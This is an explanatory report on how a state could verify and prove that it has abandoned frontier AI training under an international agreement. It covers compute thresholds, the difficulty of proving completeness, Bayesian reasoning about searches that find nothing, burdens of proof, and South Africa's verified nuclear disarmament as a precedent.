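# Proving that a state has abandoned its national frontier AI training program

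## What would a state have to stop, and why is stopping hard to prove?

Frontier AI training means building general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, do nearly all of it, using thousands of specialized chips that work together for months. Major powers increasingly see it as a national security matter, and since about 2023 researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit or halt it.

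Under any such agreement, a state that announces it has stopped must convince other states that something no longer exists, which is an old problem in arms control. Those other states, the coalition, will want a declaration, which is the state's written account of what it had, what it did and what became of it, and they will want to send inspectors to check it. No state is known to have gone through this for AI, so the writing on the subject consists of proposals, estimates and early tests.

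### What a training run takes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. Developers then fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training that shapes its behavior, and put it to use, which is called inference. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names three inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the chips that do the calculating). All three depend on people.

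The chips also need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and thousands of them can work as one machine only if a fast network connects them. Analysts commonly measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts around the clock.

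Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run cluster might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a thousand H100s for a month or ten thousand for three days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for more than nine months.

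### Which parts of a program leave traces

A national program consists of everything a state's frontier training depends on. Outsiders could see much more of some parts than of others.

| Part | Traces | What closure would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records; the chips themselves, which inspectors can count | Destruction, sale or transfer to monitored work |
| Sites | Buildings, power lines, cooling plant | Shutdown, dismantling or conversion |
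| Suppliers and money | Contracts, invoices, budgets | Cancelled orders and closed accounts |
| Staff | Payrolls, publications, the memories of colleagues | New jobs, though the knowledge stays |
| Data, code, model weights | Files, and very little else | Deletion, with no way to show that no copy survives |

Most proposals for verification start with compute, at the top of that table. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that compute is physical, countable and hard to do without, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

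Staff are a middle case, and researchers disagree about whether inspectors could monitor them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, since inspectors could interview them. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. They also point out that a state determined to cheat would staff the secret work with loyal people and keep them away from the interviewers.

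### Four claims that sound alike

When a state says "We have stopped," it can mean that it has paused training, that it has closed the program, that it no longer has the means to train frontier models, or that it will not restart. A coalition would be mistaken to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A pause concerns what known machines are doing now, so inspectors can check it by watching those machines to confirm that the chips are off or being used for something else. But a paused program keeps its engineers, code and chips, and could resume at short notice.

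Closure is a claim about an organization, namely that its teams have broken up, it has stopped ordering new chips, its sites do other work, and no second team carries on elsewhere. The evidence is mostly historical (records, budgets, interviews), together with a search for anything the state left out. Data centers can keep running after closure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers limits on research as well as on computing, envisions developers who are no longer allowed to do frontier research but still serve their existing models to customers.

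To show that the means are gone, a state would need a material balance, which checks that what it acquired equals what it used, lost, destroyed and still holds. This is at least conceivable for chips. But eliminating the chips would also end the state's ordinary AI services, which few governments would accept, and Scher and colleagues deliberately let existing chips remain for that reason. They acknowledge that a state with chips in place could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding after the loss of both the chips and the supply chain might take a decade or more.

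No inspection can establish that a state will not restart, because the claim is about the future. A coalition can instead estimate restart time, meaning how long the state would need to resume frontier training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-sized one is twelve months. A state that sold every chip but kept its weights, code and engineers could therefore resume training in about the time it takes to buy chips and put up a building. Treaties don't usually require a permanent commitment either. Most of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed have provisions for members that want to leave, and he recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. A more useful claim is that the state could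 not restart before others noticed and had time to act.

### How much training counts as none

Universities, hospitals and carmakers will still train plenty of models in a state that has abandoned frontier training, so "frontier" needs a defined threshold.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer the strictest worked example. Their draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, which matters because a state could build on old weights it had kept. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may gather more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years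 to reach 10^24 FLOP.

That limit is well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both were at best near-frontier models in 2025. The drafters deliberately set the limit low, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a ban, but at different thresholds: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

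Later work has not settled the matter. Finke keeps a cap on training compute but, in the scenario he uses to work out the notice period, sets it near what a single American data center contributes to a current frontier run. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development and deployment, but they address how to check limits more than where to set them.

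A strict limit on training compute is much harder to prove compliance with than a loose one. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the coalition has to rule out something like 100,000 chips running for most of a year, whereas under a limit of 10^24 FLOP it has to rule out a thousand chips running for a month.

Any fixed limit also becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that held for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. A single invention can produce a larger saving. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold reduction. A coalition can respond by lowering the limit, which makes proof even harder, or by restricting the research that produces the savings. Scher and colleagues favor restricting the research,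 though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea.

A usable definition of abandonment has to set a limit and a date, and it has to say whose computing counts, because developers can rent data-center capacity in another country. Under one such definition, a state has abandoned its program if, since the stated date, nobody under its jurisdiction or control has trained a model above the agreed limit, at home or on rented chips abroad, and the state has disbanded or converted the sites, teams and budgets that existed for such training. This is the claim of closure, which lets the state keep chips for other work and does not cover how quickly it could restart training.

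### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed addresses and counting what is there. They can't test completeness this way, because the declaration gives no address for anything it omits.

A state can give a credible account of what a given team does all day, but it has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their plan for overseeing large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes accounting for all the hours of a known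 data center, which is laborious but finite. Ruling out a data center that nobody has mentioned, or a large collection of chips scattered over many small sites, is much harder. That search has no natural end, and the strength of the evidence from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to detect hidden chips.

A state has a finite number of chips. As Harack and colleagues observe, the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret work, provided that no secret factory has added to the total. How much this accounting helps depends again on the threshold. If a state bought 500,000 H100s and can show inspectors 480,000 of them, it has accounted for 96 percent. The missing 20,000, if they exist and sit together, could still finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, though a run of 10^27 FLOP would take them four years.

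Nobody should expect verification to provide certainty, which it has never done in arms control. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 about the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He thought the treaty's layers of checks were enough to verify compliance.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

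States have closed nuclear weapons programs and tried to prove it, so the nuclear record is a natural source of lessons, though they apply imperfectly to AI training programs.

The chips that train a frontier model can also run chatbots, search engines and weather forecasts. Harack and colleagues call computation "fungible" for this reason, and a satellite image can show roughly how large a data center is but not what its chips are being used for. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and inspectors have dealt with that for decades. But enriched uranium leaves particles behind, so a swab from a wall can reveal years later how far it was enriched, whereas chips keep no comparable trace of past calculations. A state that closes its AI program will normally keep much of the equipment, and the coalition has to judge how it is being used.

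Governments ran the nuclear weapons programs, but private firms own most AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. A government that declares its national program closed is therefore making a claim about firms whose records it may never have seen. It could make a false declaration in good faith, or shut its own project while a company carried on.

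Stopping is also hard to prove because model weights can be copied without anything going missing. An auditor may catch the removal of uranium from a store because the store is left short by that amount, but a material balance can't reveal copied weights. Weapon blueprints are easy to copy too, but a blueprint is useless without the fissile material, whereas anyone with a set of weights can run the model on ordinary AI chips, and on far fewer of them than it took to train.

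In some respects, stopping is easier to prove for AI. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues estimate that training even a mid-level AI system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting a secret program from nothing would therefore be hard. A state is more likely to continue its existing program in secret, using chips it already had.

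### Who would ask for the proof

Each party to a halt would have to convince all the others at once that it had stopped. Scher and colleagues expect the Chinese government to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China.

The demand could also come from a joint project. Harack and colleagues list, among possible types of agreement, one in which states pursue the riskiest AI only in a single shared effort. They rate the pooling of resources as highly verifiable, since members can see what each of them contributes. It is harder to verify that no member pursues such AI outside the project. A state that wanted to join would have to show that it had closed its own program, and the existing members could keep it out until it did.

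Neither arrangement existed by December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement was absent, and diplomacy since then has pursued less ambitious measures. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In the same week the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). None of these steps requires a state to stop training. No known treaty caps training, and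 no known state has declared a frontier program closed and invited others in to check.

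## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

If inspectors spend a year looking for data centers that a state left out of its declaration and find none, the result is evidence against a hidden program. The strength of that evidence can be calculated from the search's chance of finding such a data center if one existed. The state will say that the result settles the matter. Its rivals will reply that nobody can prove a negative, which is true if proof means certainty, but is equally true of most positive claims. Or they will reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a saying that US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld applied to weapons in Iraq in 2002, but that is usually false.

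Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to a dispute among Victorian geologists. In 1895, Thomas Sheppard was defending the idea that an ice sheet had carried foreign boulders into England. A critic had asked where the ice sheet's moraine was, the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Sheppard answered that a missing ridge would not rule out the ice, and he credited the saying to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because a sea that high would have left traces all over the country and hardly any had turned up. The two arguments are compatible because a single ridge is far more likely to go missing than traces spread across a whole country.

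### Bayes' rule and the empty search

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) gives the general argument, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose inspectors are more likely to find suspicious buildings if a program exists than if it doesn't. They are then more likely to find nothing if it doesn't exist, so finding nothing lowers the probability that it does, unless that probability was already 0 or 1.

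Stephens says that finding nothing is evidence of absence only if somebody actually looked and the person drawing the conclusion uses everything they know. For example, snow without bear tracks around a cabin suggests that no bear came by, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. Likewise, if a state could erase every trace of its program, a search for those traces would be worthless.

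To put numbers on this, let p be the probability an observer gives to a hidden program before the search, and d the chance that the search would find such a program if it existed. Assume for now that inspectors never mistake an innocent site for a guilty one. After an empty search, the probability of a hidden program is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that the program exists and the inspectors missed it, and the denominator adds to this the probability that no program exists.

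Suppose a search that would detect a hidden program 80 percent of the time finds nothing. For a neutral observer who initially put the chance of a hidden program at 30 percent, the chance that a program exists and escaped the search is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06, and the chance that there is no program is 0.70. The observer's new estimate is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 percent. For a skeptic who started at 70 percent, it is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30), or about 32 percent. If a second search of the same quality also finds nothing, and its failures are independent of the first's, the estimates fall to about 2 and 9 percent.

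The calculation is quicker with odds. If a search has an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden program, it will find nothing one time in five when the state is cheating and every time when the state is honest. An empty search is therefore five times as probable if the program is closed. This factor is called the likelihood ratio, and an empty search divides the odds of a hidden program by it. Two independent searches that both find nothing divide the odds by 25. An empty search with a 50 percent chance of success divides them by only 2, and one with a 10 percent chance divides them by 1.1, which barely changes them. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose analysis Brewer summarizes, thinks the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because, although false, it is in many cases so nearly true that repeating it does no harm.

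It is a mistake to treat an empty search as a sign of guilt. In 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous, since a disciplined fifth column would be waiting for the right moment. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains the error. A fifth column might well hold back, but a community without one is even more likely to commit no sabotage, so the lack of sabotage is evidence that there is no fifth column. Likewise, if finding a data center would count as evidence of cheating, failing to find one must count as evidence of honesty, however slight.

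### Blind spots

The calculations so far assume that each new search has an independent chance of success. But if satellite analysts miss a data center because it sits inside a working steel plant, they will probably miss it again next month.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden program, if it exists, is somewhere the search can't reach. If it is within reach, each search has the same 80 percent chance of finding it as before. The table shows what each observer should believe after a run of searches that find nothing.

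| Empty searches | Neutral, no blind spot | Skeptic, no blind spot | Neutral, 10% blind spot | Skeptic, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 8% | 32% | 11% | 40% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | under 1% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

If the searches have a blind spot, the doubt stops falling at about 4 percent for the neutral observer and 19 percent for the skeptic. However many searches the inspectors run, they would still find nothing in a cheating state at least one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio can never rise above 10. The first three searches achieve most of the possible reduction in doubt.

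Nuclear inspectors had a blind spot of this kind for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the early system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite regular inspections, and more visits to the declared reactors would not have helped. Baker also finds that the strongest later systems have had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have occurred under them. That is encouraging, but a system that had missed a well-hidden program would so far have the same record.

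A state that knows which buildings inspectors will skip will hide its program in those buildings. So even if inspectors have covered 90 percent of a country's industrial buildings, the chance that a hidden program is in the rest can be higher than 10 percent. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reviews models that, for this reason, treat inspection as a game between two players. When a coalition applies Bayes' rule, it should use the chance of detecting a state that has studied the search and planned around it, which is lower than the chance of detecting a state that hid its chips at random.

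Adding a different method helps more with a blind spot than repeating the same one. Suppose the coalition adds a second method that has only a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden program, but has that chance even in the first method's blind spot. A standing reward for whistleblowers might work this way. If the second method also finds nothing, the floor halves, to about 2 percent for the neutral observer and 10 percent for the skeptic. No number of further satellite passes could have lowered it that far. Baker and colleagues propose such a mixture for AI: satellite and infrared images, the records of companies that supply data centers, news reports and social media posts, and inspections of suspect sites. A state that can disguise a building may still be unable to silence the firm that sold it the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would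 be difficult to hide, but they judge that no combination of methods could rule out even a site of that size with full confidence if the state deliberately concealed it.

Brewer also draws on a debate among geologists about when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks that seem to form only where one plate slides under another are missing from the older record. Some geologists conclude that the plates were not yet moving, and others that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the rocks. Brewer thinks it reasonable to treat the gap as evidence even when nobody had much chance of finding the rocks, because the other side must then say what destroyed them, and that can be investigated. This is a weak reason for belief but a good way to run an inspection. Inspectors can ask a skeptic who thinks a program survived an empty search how it got its electricity and where its chips came from, and each answer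 gives them something new to check.

### Why honest observers disagree

In the example, after one search the neutral observer puts the probability of a hidden program at 8 percent and the skeptic puts it at 32 percent, though both have seen the same evidence and neither has made a mistake. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, made this point about American quarrels over Soviet compliance with arms treaties. He argued that the starting belief is not mere prejudice, since it may rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture. Shared evidence moves both observers' odds by the same factor, so the skeptic's odds stay about 5.4 times the neutral observer's however much evidence they share. Strong evidence makes this gap unimportant by bringing both probabilities close to zero, but a blind spot in the search can keep them from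 ever getting that low.

They may also disagree about the search itself. The 80 percent and the 10 percent are judgments. Inspectors can test a method on data centers whose locations they already know, but nobody has tried to hide those. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) makes an argument that applies here, that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence because objective evidence needs objective likelihoods. If the skeptic puts the blind spot at 30 percent instead of 10, endless empty searches leave her at 41 percent instead of 19.

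Even colleagues who want the same outcome disagree in this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how much computing power a state could divert to a covert AI project under an international deal. Its post *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about this while writing and that they remain substantially uncertain. Governments that distrust one another are unlikely to agree more easily. A coalition that treats every doubter as acting in bad faith will misjudge some of its own members, and it would learn more by asking them which number they dispute.

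### How much doubt is acceptable

A probability does not tell a coalition what to do. Suppose it must decide whether to accept a state's claim of closure and admit it to an agreement. Let L be the cost of admitting a cheat, over and above the harm that the same cheat would do if refused, and let W be the cost of refusing an honest state. If p is now the probability of cheating after all the searches, admission has an expected cost of p × L and refusal an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Admission is the better choice when

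p < W / (L + W)

O'Neill gives a more general form of the same rule, with a separate value for each of the four combinations of cheating or complying and accusing or not accusing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, so that L equals W, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 5 percent if L is nineteen times W, and to 1 percent if L is ninety-nine times W.

For frontier AI, L could be very large, because the other members may have halted their own training while the cheating state gains a lead. W is not trivial either, because a coalition that turns away an honest state loses a member and shows other governments that they gain nothing by closing a program.

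With a threshold of 5 percent and no blind spot, the neutral observer would admit the state after two empty searches and the skeptic after three. With the 10 percent blind spot, the neutral observer needs three and the skeptic never agrees. To lower her suspicion that the state is cheating from 70 percent to 5, the evidence must be about 44 times as likely if the state is honest as if it is cheating, and the blind spot caps that ratio at 10. More searches of the same kind could not persuade her unless the blind spot shrank to about 2 percent.

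### False alarms

Real inspectors will sometimes suspect an innocent state. A cold-storage warehouse, like a data center, draws a lot of power and gives off heat day and night, and an honest ministry can lose its invoices.

O'Neill complains that specialists tend to rate a verification system only by its chance of detecting a violation. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown described an American scale on which a detection chance of 90 percent or more counted as "high confidence." But any system can score 100 percent if its users always allege a violation. A proper description gives the chance of an accusation both when the state is cheating and when it isn't, and shows how the two change with the amount of evidence inspectors require before accusing.

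Suppose the 80 percent search also raises a false alarm against one honest state in ten. An empty result is then slightly weaker evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 instead of 5. An alarm is eight times as probable from a cheat as from an honest state, so it raises the neutral observer's estimate that the state is cheating from 30 to 77 percent, and the skeptic's from 70 to 95. Repetition has a larger effect, because an honest state that goes through ten independent searches has a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the coalition treated any alarm as proof of guilt, it would reject most of the honest states that it searched this thoroughly. It therefore needs a way to follow up an alarm, usually by sending someone to look inside the building.

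O'Neill's main result is that a better system can leave inspectors *less* sure what an alarm means, because governments are less likely to cheat when they know the inspectors are good. Suppose this knowledge lowers the probability of cheating to 5 percent before any search, and the improved search has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. An alarm is now sixteen times as likely from a cheat as from an honest state, yet it raises the probability that the state is cheating to only 46 percent. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that would yield unambiguous evidence, and by that standard the improved search is worse than the old one. But it is better overall, because fewer states cheat and it wrongly implicates fewer honest ones.

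Spies and satellites can raise false alarms too. *After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend 2003), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considered what should follow when a search finds nothing. Friend, who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation at the US Department of Defense, was writing in the months after the invasion of Iraq, when American and British forces had failed to find the weapons their governments had described. Critics of arms control had long warned that weak inspections would miss violations and so clear states that were cheating. Friend concluded that people had underestimated the opposite danger, that intelligence agencies would report violations that didn't exist. Even then, he found it "very difficult to believe" that nothing would ultimately turn up. Like the skeptic in the example, he had a strong prior that a few months of empty searching had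 weakened but not removed.

### Who carries the burden of proof

A burden of proof decides cases where the evidence shows neither clear guilt nor clear innocence. If the burden is on the inspectors, the coalition treats a state as compliant until the probability of cheating is high, perhaps 95 percent. If it is on the state, the coalition withholds acceptance until that probability is low, perhaps 5 percent. On the same evidence, a state with a 20 percent probability of cheating passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Choosing who bears the burden therefore means choosing a threshold, which should depend on the same two costs, L and W.

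Friend observes that the burden of proof has traditionally fallen on the inspectors. In multilateral diplomacy, governments generally accepted a lack of proof as evidence of compliance, even when many of them suspected cheating. He asks whether a state whose conduct is seriously ambiguous should instead have to prove a negative, or at least meet a higher standard, as the Security Council required of Iraq in a dispute that lasted more than a decade. A state's inability or unwillingness to dispel reasonable doubt seems to him a firmer basis for that standard than guesses about its intentions, which he considers too subjective. He cites South Africa as a state that met such a standard by opening its documents and sites.

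Shifting the burden of proof to the state also changes what evidence the coalition receives. The state knows what it bought and whom it employed, and can show this far more easily than inspectors can reconstruct it. Once the coalition expects such records, their absence is evidence of cheating. Suppose 70 percent of honest states could produce a full set of purchase records, and 20 percent of cheats could forge one. Missing records would then raise the neutral observer's estimate that the state is cheating from 30 percent to 53 percent. But three in ten honest states would come under this added suspicion only because of poor record-keeping. The coalition therefore has to ask for evidence that an honest state would normally have, or failure to supply it means very little.

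An inspector can also leave its verdict open when a search is unfinished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, states that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead. Its strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 eligible states in 2024. It did not accuse 61 others of hiding anything, but it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activity.

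Friend wanted more than an open verdict for the worst cases, so he proposed that governments agree in advance on stricter standards for states of serious concern, with a presumption in international law that action must follow if a state fails to meet them. "The non-proliferation regime needs teeth," he wrote, "and the teeth need legitimacy." He acknowledged that the Security Council would still have to agree on when to invoke the standards, that nobody had settled the criteria, and that the United States would hesitate to expose its own biological defense programs to them. A suspected state might also refuse intrusive inspections if it expected an attack whatever the inspectors found. An agreement on AI would face similar resistance. Once a particular government is under suspicion, others will argue for a lenient standard or an impossible one depending on whether they are its friends or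 enemies. The drafters could at least avoid that argument by fixing the threshold and the list of required records before anyone knows which state will have to meet them.

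## How did South Africa show that its nuclear weapons program was over?

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up, and Friend treated it as the model of a state that met a heavy burden of proof. South Africa dismantled the weapons in secret and destroyed most of the paperwork before telling the world they had existed. Inspectors still came to believe the program was over, mainly because they could work out how much bomb material the country had ever made.

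### From secret dismantlement to an open invitation

South Africa's bombs used highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made the HEU at a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, and the state arms company Armscor built most of the bombs at a nearby site called the Circle. When the government decided in November 1989 to end the program, it had six finished devices and the uranium core of a seventh.

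South Africa's enrichment plant shut in February 1990, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). On 26 February President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the devices, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, on 10 July 1991. Armscor, the state arms company, returned the last of the highly enriched uranium on 6 September, so none of it was in a bomb by the time South Africa had to declare it. Ten days later a safeguards agreement took effect, which opened all the country's nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and on 30 October South Africa submitted its initial report, a list of all the nuclear material it held.

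The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Kelley (2023) points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had no duty to explain what the uranium had been for. Outside observers correctly guessed that it came from a weapons program, and so did the inspectors. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspection team, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by the American national laboratory PNNL, that there was far too much HEU to be fuel for the country's research reactor. He says that if South Africa had not admitted to having made weapons, the IAEA would have had to say so itself.

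President F. W. de Klerk admitted in parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of the program's documents, and officials destroyed the last of them the day before the speech. He then invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check the program's whole history. The government gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the program and considered visits to other sites case by case.

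### The first verdict missed the weapons

By then the IAEA had already checked whether South Africa's list was complete. Its member states had requested the check in September 1991, and a year later the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that inspectors had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete.

The inspectors had come very close to the weapons program. Acting on information from elsewhere, they had asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts in the 1970s for an underground nuclear test. They found a corrugated-metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples and saw no sign of nuclear testing. At the AEC's main site, they also visited Building 5000, which their hosts called an abandoned general-purpose reactor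 laboratory. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the early weapons work probably took place there.

The 1992 conclusion was accurate but incomplete. Nobody had ever exploded a device at Vastrap, and the Circle no longer held any uranium, so it did not belong on a list of nuclear facilities. But South Africa had let the inspectors into every place they asked to see without telling them about the six bombs it had built. They would have written much the same report about a country that had never built a bomb, so the fact that they found nothing was almost no evidence about whether South Africa had once had a weapons program (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

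### Counting the uranium

The inspectors had more success with the uranium itself. VERTIC, a research group that specializes in verification, calls South Africa the only case in which inspectors have tried to verify how much bomb material an enrichment program had made outside international inspection (VERTIC 2021).

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted waste, called tails. The process moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying any, so

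uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails + losses

If inspectors know the feed and the tails, they can calculate the product and compare it with what the state has declared. If the state has declared less, it may be hiding the difference.

The plant's managers had measured the product carefully, but they had no formal program for measuring the tails, which they regarded as nearly worthless. Cochran reports that the tails filled about 600 cylinders, usually with five or six layers in each, and that their uranium-235 content had varied over the years from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. When the inspectors calculated the balance in 1992, they found what they called an "apparent discrepancy."

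Cochran's figures show how much uncertainty the waste created. South Africa estimated that the plant had left 370,643 kilograms of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 percent, against 0.711 percent in the feed. The difference comes to 945 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the most that could have ended up in HEU. But the average was uncertain by 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kilograms, and the usual 95 percent margin is twice that, 526 kilograms. That is enough for about eleven South African bombs, each of which contained roughly 48 kilograms of uranium-235.

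The AEC said publicly that the uncertainty was more than five times as large as the discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred a discrepancy of 88 to 105 kilograms, or about two bombs' worth, with the declared stock the lower figure. A discrepancy that far inside the measurement error doesn't justify an accusation, but it doesn't clear the state either, because a government that had hidden two bomb cores could have produced the same figures. Governments can also lose track of this much material without hiding any. In 2009, the US plutonium stock was 2.4 tons smaller than the government's own records implied (Göttsche, 2024, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories*).

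To narrow the gap, the inspectors asked how much HEU the plant could have produced in its lifetime. To answer that, they needed the plant's operating history. Safeguards agreements oblige a state to keep records for only five years, but the AEC had kept many of its own since the mid-1970s, including registers of feed and product, logs of which stages were running, and electricity consumption from 1980 onward.

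The plant's production history was hard to reconstruct. A chemical reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen mixed with it shut the plant down in August 1979, and it did not yield HEU again until July 1981. For half of 1986 it made low-enriched fuel for power stations. Cochran counts 115.5 months of HEU production in about fifteen years of operation. The process also lost uranium in ways specific to its gas mixture and building materials, and the inspectors needed the plant's former operators and scientists to explain these losses. Without that help, the inspector in charge of the reconstruction told PNNL, "we would've had no chance." He reconstructed the fifteen-year history with a hand calculator and settled on a figure before he knew what South Africa had declared.

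The records might have been forged. South Africa would not let them leave the country, but it released some samples, and agencies from several countries, including the FBI, tested the ink and paper. All of their results matched the dates on the records. The inspector had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognize the habits of individual clerks.

The work took nearly two years, according to *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Sharp, 2013). By September 1993 the team had re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC officials, and the discrepancy had shrunk substantially. The inspectors thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the feed, product and tails were consistent with one another, and that the plant could have made about as much HEU as South Africa had declared.

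The IAEA also traced where the enriched uranium went. Neither of its reports gives the totals in kilograms, and South African officials argued against publishing the totals because all the material was in one place. The best public figures are the estimates in Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015).

| Use by September 1991 | HEU (kg) | Uranium-235 in it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
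| Nuclear weapons | 478 | 418 |
| Fuel for the Safari-1 research reactor | 213 | 98 |
| Blending into power-station fuel | 169 | 111 |
| A small experimental reactor | 5 | 2 |
| Not assigned to a major program | 128 | 48 |
| Total | 993 | 677 |

Of the 478 kilograms of HEU that went to the weapons program, about 385 ended up in the seven cores, about 88 became scrap that the program recycled, and about 6 were lost. The inspectors audited the records of transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU it had received for weapons.

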